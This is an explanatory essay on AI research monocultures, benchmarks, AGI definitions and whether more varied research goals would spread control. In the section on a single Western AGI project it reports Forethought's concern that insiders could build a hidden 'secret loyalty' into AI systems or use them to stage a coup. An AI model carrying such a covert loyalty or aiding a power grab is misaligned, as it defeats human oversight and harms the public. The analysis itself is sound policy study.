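# Research monocultures in AI and whether more varied research goals spread control

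## What counts as a research monoculture and as concentrated control

A research monoculture is a field in which one goal, method or measure of success takes most of the effort and the alternatives dwindle. The word comes from farming, where growing a single crop can yield a great deal at the expense of biodiversity. Koch and Peterson (2024) applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They argue that the field concentrates on building ever-larger deep learning models (programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data) and that other lines of research have declined as this one grew.

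Several of the leading AI companies also share the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some scholars argue that a field with a single aim like this puts money, computing power and decisions in few hands, and that more varied aims would spread them. The disagreement about this is partly over evidence and partly over what the terms mean, because a field can be uniform in more than one respect and control can be concentrated in more than one place.

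### Goals, methods and measures of success

A goal is what researchers want a technology to do, and a method is how they build it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, illustrate the difference with the automobile, which engineers could build around a combustion engine, a steam engine or an electric motor. The combustion engine became the dominant design, and until recently almost every car had one. Economists call it lock-in when leaving a dominant design costs more than staying with it, even if another would be better.

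Methods can be uniform while goals vary. People use deep learning to run search engines, find tumours in medical scans and play the board game Go. Researchers can also share a goal but pursue it in different ways. Koch and Peterson describe the first decades of AI as a period when researchers had many competing theories of how to make a machine that could think.

A measure of success is the standard a field uses to decide that one piece of work is better than another. Scientists reviewing each other's papers usually weigh several values, such as accuracy, simplicity, theoretical importance and how well a result explains something. Koch and Peterson argue that AI research came to rely on predictive accuracy alone. A uniform measure can encourage a uniform method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how the two reinforce each other, because tests of accuracy favour large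 deep learning models, and those models are opaque, which makes them harder to judge in any other way. Measure and method are still separate, and a funder could try to change one without changing the other.

Here, plurality of research goals means that substantial resources go to several different aims. Ten laboratories trying ten designs for AGI have different methods but the same goal, while a laboratory forecasting floods and another translating for hospital patients have different goals, even if both use deep learning. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call for more variety in both goals and methods. In practice, they want computing resources spread more evenly across goals and approaches, where most might otherwise go to AGI.

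AGI may not count as one goal, because definitions of it differ. OpenAI's public definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud, the term's first known user, wrote in 1997 of systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any operation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of consensus" for the way a shared name can hide different aims. Anyone counting the goals in AI research therefore has to decide whether to count the names or the aims behind them.

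Research monoculture differs from two related ideas. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses Messeri and Crockett's distinction between monocultures of knowing, where everyone does science in the same way, and monocultures of knowers, where everyone does it from the same standpoint. Goals, methods and measures mostly concern the former, though a narrow set of people may well choose a narrow set of goals. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers, such as a country's employers, rely on the same algorithm or model. That could happen even if the research behind it had been very diverse.

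### Benchmarks and targets of intelligence

AI researchers usually measure success by scoring and ranking systems on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed task, dataset and metric. American defence funders made this practice standard from the late 1980s. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public ranking. They use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an example.

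The learning problem in MNIST is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the most common version of the dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Researchers fit a model to the training images and then evaluate it on the test images, which should not have been used in training. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly, and the public ranking orders models by it. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or roughly 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, so researchers regard MNIST as essentially solved.

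Strictly speaking, such a score describes performance on those 10,000 images. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions that together allow a conclusion about new digits:

- The test images are independent of the model, which rules out training on them.
- They are independent samples from the same population as the new digits.
- There are enough of them for the average error to be a good estimate.

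The second condition was once a problem for the digits that MNIST is drawn from. The US standards institute had collected one set from census workers and another from high-school students. Programs that misread fewer than 1% of the census workers' digits misread about 10% of the students'. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before making their own split.

Decades of reuse also threaten the first condition, since researchers may gradually tune their methods to a test set that everyone can see. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, checked this by reconstructing 50,000 MNIST test digits that the creators had never distributed. The error rates on the familiar digits were slightly off, but the ranking of the methods remained broadly reliable. These results, which the authors call limited, suggest that for MNIST, at least, a heavily used benchmark can remain a decent guide to which method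 is better even when its error rates are no longer exact.

A target of intelligence is a single level or score of intelligence that people treat as the field's goal. In *A Definition of AGI*, for example, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, weight each at 10%, and define AGI as a score of 100%. They score OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. They let testers use whatever tasks best probe each ability at the time, and say explicitly that their definition is not a dataset.

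The single score depends on how much weight each area gets. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so giving mathematics more weight and memory less would have put the same model closer to AGI. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten areas, but they report a profile that compares a system with a sample of adults in each area. The profile doesn't specify how much a strength in one area should make up for a weakness in another.

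People often substitute a benchmark for a target. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tests. Researchers had come to treat high scores on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of whoever assembled it, so it cannot represent an ability that is supposed to apply everywhere. They accept that benchmarks are useful for tightly defined tasks.

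A recent result shows that a model can get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark without reaching the goal behind it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a system has to work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

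A field can also have many benchmarks without having intelligence as its target. Freiesleben and Zezulka list prominent benchmarks in meteorology, medicine, materials science and legal studies. Each serves its own purpose, and there is no need to combine their scores.

### Where control can gather

Control is concentrated when only a few actors can decide what to build, who may use it, or what it does to others. These actors may control any of four different things.

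The process starts with inputs: computing power (compute), data and skilled staff. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even top research universities have a fraction of the compute that many corporations use, which gives industry researchers an advantage in setting the field's goals. Holding inputs is a means to control, but it does not always amount to control. For example, a supplier that must serve all customers on equal terms may decide very little even if it owns a lot of hardware.

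Decisions about research are choices about which projects to fund, which results to reward and which tests to use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build those systems and benefit when others adopt them. If that is right, a company can influence the direction of research well outside its own laboratories.

The owner of a finished system can set its price and terms of use, or withdraw it. This matters most for a general-purpose model, a single model that serves many tasks and is often built into other companies' products, because thousands of businesses can depend on its owner. An owner can give up much of this power by publishing the model for anyone to run, but that doesn't change who controls the compute needed to train its successor.

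The organization that uses a system often holds the power over the people it affects. A police force that licenses a face recognition program decides whose face to search for and what happens after a match, even though it may have had no part in the research and own none of the code. Face recognition is a narrow system, meaning one that developers build for a single task or domain. Courts have similar power when they use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, as do employers when they use software to sort applicants.

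### Ten projects and one index

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They take each participant's share of a market, square it and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of participants' shares, which gives large shares extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market. The department uses whole percentages and gets 2,600 out of a maximum of 10,000. The same shares written as fractions give 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26, where a monopoly would score 1. The fractional scale is less common in official documents, as ProMarket notes in *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024), but it is easier to read. When n participants have equal shares, the index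 is 1/n.

The index works as well for goals, owners or suppliers as it does for firms. Klinger and colleagues apply it to the topics of AI papers, alongside other measures that also reflect how different the topics are.

In a field with ten research projects of equal size, each project has a share of 0.1. If all ten pursue the same goal but each belongs to a different organisation, the index for goals is 1 and the index for owners is ten times 0.1², or 0.1. If each project has its own goal but one organisation owns them all, the index is 0.1 for goals and 1 for owners. The projects could also have ten different goals and ten different owners but all rent compute from the same cloud supplier. The index is then 0.1 for both goals and owners, but 1 for suppliers.

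| Ten equal projects | Goals | Owners | Cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, ten owners, ten suppliers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten goals, one owner, ten suppliers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ten goals, ten owners, one supplier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

One could add a column for customers. If the ten projects each built a different surveillance tool and sold it to the same national police force, the customer index would be 1, whatever the other columns contained.

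The index depends on how one sorts things into categories. Someone who grouped the ten goals into two equal families would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. The index also measures shares, which are only a rough guide to control. Ten owners with a tenth each may all answer to the same investor.

Even so, the example shows that variety of goals and spread of control are logically independent, because a field can be high or low on either one regardless of the other. Any link between them has to be causal. Pursuing one very expensive goal may drive out everyone who cannot afford it, or those who already hold the resources may choose the goal that suits them. Only evidence about actual research fields can show whether either happens, and how strongly.

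*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known statement of the case against a single goal, says that pursuing autonomous, human-surpassing intelligence "necessarily implies centralizing decision-making authority". That is too strong as a logical claim. Elsewhere the paper calls centralisation a practical consequence of the agenda, which is a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine.

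Critics of making intelligence the single target of AI research argue that it concentrates capital and decisions in a small group, and that a plurality of research goals would spread them. Defenders of shared targets reply that AI research converged because the approach worked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents the deep learning revolution of the 2010s as a triumph for benchmarking. Other critics doubt that more varied goals would spread control, arguing that many narrow systems with different goals can concentrate it just as well as one general system.

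## The case that a single target of intelligence concentrates control

Siddarth and six colleagues published their case in December 2021. The group included an economist, a political theorist and a machine learning researcher, and three of the seven worked at Microsoft, whose spending on AI they criticise. They object to what they call "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the largest laboratories then funded, built and described it. They preferred this phrase to AGI because AGI names an end state and they wanted to criticise a present practice. Many of them also thought AGI was too poorly defined to oppose. They don't object to deep learning itself, and they think many of its techniques are useful.

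### From a human standard to a small group

The paper starts from the stated aims of three laboratories. OpenAI wanted AGI, and its definition specified that the systems should be "highly autonomous". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, wanted human-level AI. From these aims, the argument runs as follows:

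1. Laboratories define success as matching and then surpassing people across the whole range of human abilities.
2. The machine has to do this autonomously, without human input or oversight.
3. A laboratory can therefore make a stronger claim to success if it puts more resources "inside the box" and involves fewer people in creating the system.
4. A small group of engineers ends up directing a great deal of capital and infrastructure.

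A hospital that wants better diagnoses could buy software that helps doctors and nurses pool what they have noticed about a patient, or a program that makes the diagnosis alone. Both might save the same number of lives, but only the second would count as progress towards machine intelligence. If the argument is right, a field that measures its progress by intelligence will fund whoever builds the second.

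The laboratories' own statements are good evidence that they measured machines against people, but weaker evidence about autonomy. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that LeCun's phrase barely touches on autonomy, and that DeepMind often avoided focusing single-mindedly on comparisons with humans.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that involving fewer people makes a system look more successful, which the paper defends in a single sentence. The claim seems to confuse independence from a system's users with independence from its builders. A program can work without help from its users even if thousands of engineers built it, and benchmarks generally score the system regardless of how many people made it.

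Siddarth and colleagues offer a better reason elsewhere in the paper. They argue that talk of autonomous machines hides both the human labour behind them and how much a small technical elite governs their operation. On this account, many people may contribute to a system, but few get credit for it or a say in what it does.

To show how concentrated investment had become, Siddarth and colleagues compare OpenAI with the Soviet Union. They say that Microsoft, through OpenAI, invested $1 billion in a single year in the language model GPT-3, developed by a staff of about 150. That is roughly $6.7 million per employee, which they say is about the same as Soviet investment in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency. They infer that the GPT-3 investment must be one of the largest ever directed by so small a group.

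The comparison doesn't establish much about control. The Soviet ratio has no cited source. The calculation also measures money per head, so a three-person office managing a family fortune of $20 million would score about as high as OpenAI did, whereas Gosplan planned the investment of an entire economy. OpenAI's 150 employees also didn't jointly decide how to spend the $1 billion, since Microsoft had chosen to invest it and managers set the budgets. The actual decision-makers may have been far fewer than 150, or may have included people outside the laboratory.

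Siddarth and colleagues also describe a pressure towards central control that doesn't depend on how autonomy is measured. People who expect AGI to bring spectacular benefits have a reason to give a talented group whatever it asks for, while those who fear that AGI could destroy humanity have a reason to want only a few, tightly supervised people to handle it. This argument seems more plausible than the one about staff numbers, because it relies only on people believing that one technology matters more than any other.

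One objection is that capitalism concentrates power and the pursuit of intelligence has little to do with it. The paper replies that companies often optimise measures, such as clicks, that are poor guides even to their own long-run profit. It blames the habit of turning complicated questions into optimisation problems. That habit may explain why a company chose a bad metric, but not why a few companies own so much. The examples also fit poorly with a criticism of the pursuit of intelligence, because software that ranks posts by expected clicks is a narrow system, as are the programs that the paper criticises for deciding on loans and insurance premiums.

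### What a vague goal leaves undecided

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the more modest claim that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin says that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI. If so, removing AGI as a goal would reduce those problems but not eliminate them. Three of the six traps directly concern who decides what AI is for.

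A "goal lottery" occurs when incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that lacks enough scientific, engineering or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to definitions of AGI based on economic value, and to researchers who chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation. If rewards can determine a field's goal, whoever hands out the rewards has a lot of influence over that goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of the ARC puzzles, a benchmark meant to encourage new approaches, because media attention turned them into another score to chase.

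Their historical example is deep learning, which researchers sidelined for decades while industry invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The episode shows that a field can converge on the wrong approach. It is also awkward for critics of today's convergence, because deep learning is now the dominant method. And because the example concerns methods, it only indirectly supports a claim about goals.

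"Generality debt" is the practice of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it should do. The name comes from technical debt, which refers to software shortcuts that make problems harder to fix later. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, tells Hendrix that developers collect newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, train a model on them and call the result general. They can do this without deciding what the data should include or which uses matter most. Their choices still shape the system, but nobody outside the company has had a chance to debate them. Mitchell adds that developers who believe a system covers medicine and mathematics see little need to involve people from those fields.

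Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "normalized exclusion" for the way AI research leaves out affected communities, other disciplines and researchers who cannot afford large computers. They think the gap in computing power is especially stark when AGI is the goal, because current efforts to reach it depend on enormous scale. Eryk Salvaggio, a coauthor, told Hendrix that the people working on AGI are a self-selecting group. He said people need an interest in AGI to start working on it, that interest usually means accepting some of the beliefs around it, and the rewards and resources go to those who have accepted them. The mechanism is plausible, but Salvaggio does not measure how many people it turns away.

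Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their call to spread computing resources over more goals by citing research in which diverse groups solved problems better. That research suggests that variety helps people find good answers, but it doesn't show that variety spreads control. Public programmes that give academics access to large computers, which the paper also mentions, would do more to change who decides.

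Some researchers would rather keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this view seriously and say they cannot rule out that it would work. They give three reasons for rejecting it:

- People often want AGI as a goal because it offers the field one large unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
- The words "intelligence" and "general" carry so much cultural weight that even a careful definition would feed hype, which interested parties use to support their calls for more power and resources.
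- Researchers chasing AGI tend to lose sight of people's needs. If the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

The argument that a single target conflicts with pluralism will persuade only people who already want pluralism. The goal of benefiting human beings is also at least as open to interpretation as AGI, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want democratic processes to settle what it means. The point about hype is the most relevant to control, and evidence could test it. If it is right, a precise definition like the ten-part score from Hendrycks and colleagues would clarify what AGI means without changing who gets the money.

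### Mathematicians and other people's benchmarks

Mathematics is a recent example of outside companies bringing their own measure of success into a discipline. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, said that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett describes companies racing to solve the most prominent open problems to show what their models can do.

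The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that a solution is no longer a reliable sign that understanding has grown. Solving a famous problem used to almost always require new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Companies can now produce solutions quickly and announce them before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", and they say the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

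Mathematicians had voiced similar worries that June in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Michael Harris, who helped write it, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that publicity about AI milestones distorts the image of what mathematics is for. He says in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main laboratories are using mathematics to attract investment. If so, these companies picked their targets partly to impress investors, much as the goal lottery idea would predict.

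Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians have never shared one goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as the means. Gowers thinks this mixture has been good for the subject. His argument for plurality also applies to the medallists, because naming understanding as the primary goal risks telling many of their colleagues that they have the wrong temperament.

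In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, argues that universities and journals rewarded mathematicians for producing papers long before AI companies arrived, so the companies became very good at something the profession already counted. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies on the same site that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand.

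The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories within five days, which shows how widely mathematicians share the concern. It contains no figures on abandoned lines of research or departing students, but Gowers describes one concrete case. His group in Cambridge studies how people find proofs, in the hope of teaching computers to do the same. Large language models learned to prove interesting theorems without those insights, so the group's original goal became harder to justify and it lost one of its main motivations. Gowers still considers the work valuable. No company told the group to stop, and OpenAI has no power over its aims, so this is a loss of variety without any transfer of authority.

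Companies have a kind of control here, because they decide which problems to attack, how much computing power to spend and when to announce the results. But mathematicians still run journals, prizes and hiring committees. How much the companies' benchmark matters in the long run depends partly on whether those institutions adopt it.

### One goal, one project or several rivals

A shared goal would concentrate control much further if it led to a single project. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The Manhattan Project was the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission describes AGI as at least equal to people in every cognitive domain and better than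 the sharpest human minds at every task. Axios (2025) linked the proposal to a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

The recommendation fits a warning from three years earlier, when Siddarth and colleagues argued that an AI race between China and the West would push both towards Manhattan Project-like programmes, and so towards the same central control. But a government programme could pay several competing companies, so the commission's wording doesn't settle how many projects there would be. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

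Distrust of concentrated power can also lead people to favour state ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Nationalisation would take control from private owners, but it would give one government control over companies that had been independent of it and of each other.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. Because every project in the comparison is trying to build AGI, it shows what happens when the number of owners changes and the goal stays the same. Forethought, a research organisation, expects a single project to concentrate power in three ways:

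- It would have more resources than any one of several rivals, and there would be fewer outside experts able and willing to expose wrongdoing.
- It would have less reason to sell good AI services cheaply, so everyone else would have less access to advanced systems.
- It would probably work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

At the extreme, Forethought worries that a small group inside a single project could stage a coup. The group could find it easier to keep the best systems to itself, or to build in a secret loyalty that nobody else has the expertise to detect. The project's founders could limit its legal powers and require it to sell access through many companies. Forethought thinks these safeguards would be easier to abandon than competition, because they would depend on policy, while a competing company has to serve its customers to survive.

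There are also arguments for a single project. Competing projects may neglect safety in order to be first, and a single project might protect its models better from theft, though it would be a more tempting target. Forethought's best guess is that one project would probably be worse overall because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain. It expects how well projects are run to matter more than whether there is one or several.

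Forethought also explains why rising costs need not leave only one project standing. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. More generally, if total revenue is R and each project costs C, then n projects with equal revenue can all break even as long as

R/n ≥ C, or n ≤ R/C.

If total revenue were $500 billion and each project cost $100 billion, there would be room for five projects. If the cost rose to $250 billion at the same revenue, there would be room for two. An expensive goal therefore pushes towards fewer owners, as critics of AGI say, but it leads to a single owner only when total revenue is less than twice the cost of a project.

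The calculation assumes that rivals split the market evenly, but they might not, especially if one project used its AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead. Forethought thinks governments could limit such a lead, for instance by requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one.

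The claim that pursuing human-surpassing intelligence "necessarily" centralises decisions is false if it means that one organisation must end up in charge. Siddarth and colleagues themselves name three laboratories with different owners that shared this vision in 2021.

A weaker version of the claim holds. Rivals with the same goal can check one another on price, safety and honesty, but they don't offer the public a choice of goal. Someone who prefers tools that help nurses to a machine that replaces them gains little from three companies racing to build the machine. A small group can therefore still decide what gets built, even when no single company dominates.

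Changing the goal might not spread control. One of the paper's main examples of a better direction is AlphaFold, which helps medical researchers by predicting the structure of proteins, something people do badly. DeepMind, a subsidiary of Alphabet, made it. Another favorable example is OpenAI's work on Copilot, a programming assistant that belongs to Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Both systems had goals closer to the ones the paper recommends, but large technology companies still controlled them.

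Besides a change of goal, Siddarth and colleagues want the people a technology affects to help set its aims, and those who supply the data to share in the benefits. They also want developers to measure and report how much a project is likely to concentrate wealth, resources and decision-making. The projects they admire most, including Wikipedia and Taiwan's online consultations, have unusual goals and also let very many people take part. Because these examples combine both features, they cannot show whether the variety of goals would have spread control without the participation.

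## The case that shared targets earned their place

Defenders of convergence argue that AI researchers settled on shared targets because the alternatives did worse. They say common tests made research faster and let outsiders win, while general methods kept overtaking specialised ones. Some also believe that intelligence is a single capacity, and others that high fixed costs would favour large organisations whatever the field's goal. These arguments support different kinds of uniformity. The record of shared tests is a reason to keep using them, but justifying a shared goal requires a further argument.

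### Tests that anyone can rerun

The fullest account of why shared tests worked comes from a statistician at Stanford. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the speed of recent progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which a field has when any researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes and start changing it. This takes three things:

- Researchers share their data.
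- They share their code, so that others can repeat the whole procedure exactly.
- They take part in challenges, meaning open contests on a shared benchmark.

The process stalls if a field lacks shared data, shared code or a shared challenge. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a leaderboard, but teams mostly kept their code private and so could not build on each other's work. Some medical researchers share code and a task but cannot share patients' records. Others publish data and code but set no challenge, so there is no score to beat. When a field has all three, someone posts a better score, and others download the code, change something and try to improve on it.

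Other sciences often lack usable shared code and reproducible workflows. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication effort in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced.

Shared tests can also spread influence, because a good score counts even when the researcher who earned it has no reputation. In an interview for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on ImageNet. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without such benchmarks. Similarly, scores in protein research's long-running prediction contest jumped when machine learning researchers entered.

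Donoho is too optimistic about the largest models when he concludes that the "supposed monopoly of big tech on AI research" is a misleading story. An outsider who can download the leader's code still needs the leader's computing power to improve on it, and companies no longer publish everything. In *metascience of pull requests*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) agrees with Donoho about what drove progress but argues that closed models undermine it. Researchers who prompt a company's secret model are studying a proprietary product, and even when a company publishes its model, they usually don't know what data it learned from. A company that announces its scores but withholds its code and data has kept only the challenge, one of Donoho's three ingredients. Recht would impose just one new norm on the field, openness about code, data and models.

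Donoho's other examples show that shared tests don't require a shared goal. In one contest, more than 100 competitors looked for subgroups of patients in simulated drug-trial data, with a first prize of $30,000. In another, chemists competed to reconstruct molecular measurements from incomplete samples. Each community had its own common task, and neither was trying to build a general intelligence. Someone who wants more varied research goals could use Donoho's argument to ask for better benchmarks for the neglected ones.

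### Rankings, scores and the wrong hill

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting almost every criticism of them, including that they narrow research, reward gaming and give large technology companies a structural advantage. Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but researchers published it online. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and asks why they worked anyway.

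Model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although scores don't. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Models that rank highly on it also tend to rank highly on ImageNet, whose pictures are far more varied. To test this further, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

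Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show researchers which design is better, and as a certificate, to show buyers how well a system works. Defenders of benchmarks usually have the first use in mind, and critics the second. But even as a compass, a faulty benchmark can lead a whole field in the wrong direction.

Machine learning researchers often talk of "hill climbing", which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. They have started to automate it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an AI agent receives a scientific task, eight powerful processors and 12 hours, and is told to hill-climb the task's metric without seeing the test data.

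A field that advances this way will tend to choose goals that allow hill climbing. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht (2026) credits competitive testing with the field's greatest successes but warns that "once you declare your expectations and metrics, everything becomes optimization". Kyunghyun Cho, whom Goldblum and colleagues also interviewed, thinks the field spends far too much effort on problems whose answers are cheap to check. Cho, who also works on antibody design at the drug company Genentech, would like more research on problems where every round of development is expensive.

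Defenders of shared targets can reply that more goals become measurable over time. Predicting the shape of a protein, for example, became a contest because scientists made the effort to organise one. That is a fair reply for goals that have a right answer. It helps less with a goal such as a good relationship between a nurse and a patient, where people may disagree about what to measure and a convenient measure can replace the goal itself.

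Hardt's defence weakens as models become more general. Companies train language models on much of the internet, so a high score may mean only that a model was trained on similar questions. Hardt thinks researchers can correct for this by giving every model the same training on such questions before the test.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a harder problem. Suppose models are ranked by their average position across three tasks, and model A leads model B because it wins two tasks and loses the third. Now add two weak models that take the last two places on the tasks A won but finish between B and A on the third. A's positions are now first, first and fourth, while B's are second, second and first, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders.

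The evidence for shared tests is strongest for single, well-defined tasks. It is weakest for a target like AGI, where measuring progress requires some way of combining performance on very different tasks.

### One capacity or many

A single target would make more sense if intelligence were a single thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers often hold without stating them. Intelligence realists think one universal capacity underlies intelligent behaviour in people, animals and machines, and that scientists can discover it and use it to compare systems. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common scale. Many researchers fall somewhere between the two.

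Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist view a mathematical form in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game, which responds to those actions and gives rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
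- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- w(μ) is the weight of that environment. Legg and Hutter used 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

If there are just two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent A that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other scores about 0.116. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0 and scores about 0.094, so A counts as more intelligent. With equal weights of one half, A would score 0.5 and B 0.75, which reverses the order. Anyone using the formula has to decide which environments matter, much as anyone using the ten-part AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues has to decide which abilities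 matter. Nobody can calculate the formula's score exactly for a real system, because no program can find K for every environment.

Pluralists deny that such a sum means anything. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Realists answer that ants and people both find approximate solutions to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists think that problem exists only in the description an observer imposes on the ant. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a difficulty too. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, almost every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing.

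The two sides interpret the same scaling results differently. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers increase its size, data and compute. In a simple version, the error is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. If a were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about a fifth.

| Result | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
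|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve steadily at many tasks | They are converging on one general capacity | They are getting better at the tasks people chose to test |
| An ability appears suddenly at a certain size | The model has made a real leap in reasoning | A pass-or-fail test has hidden gradual progress |
| A model fails at planning or physical common sense | It needs more scale or a missing component | It works in a basically different way from a mind |

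Arithmetic supports the pluralist explanation of at least some sudden leaps, because steady improvement on each step of a problem can look like a jump in the overall pass rate. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets them all right. At 50% accuracy per step, it passes about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% it passes 35% of the time, and at 99% it passes 90% of the time.

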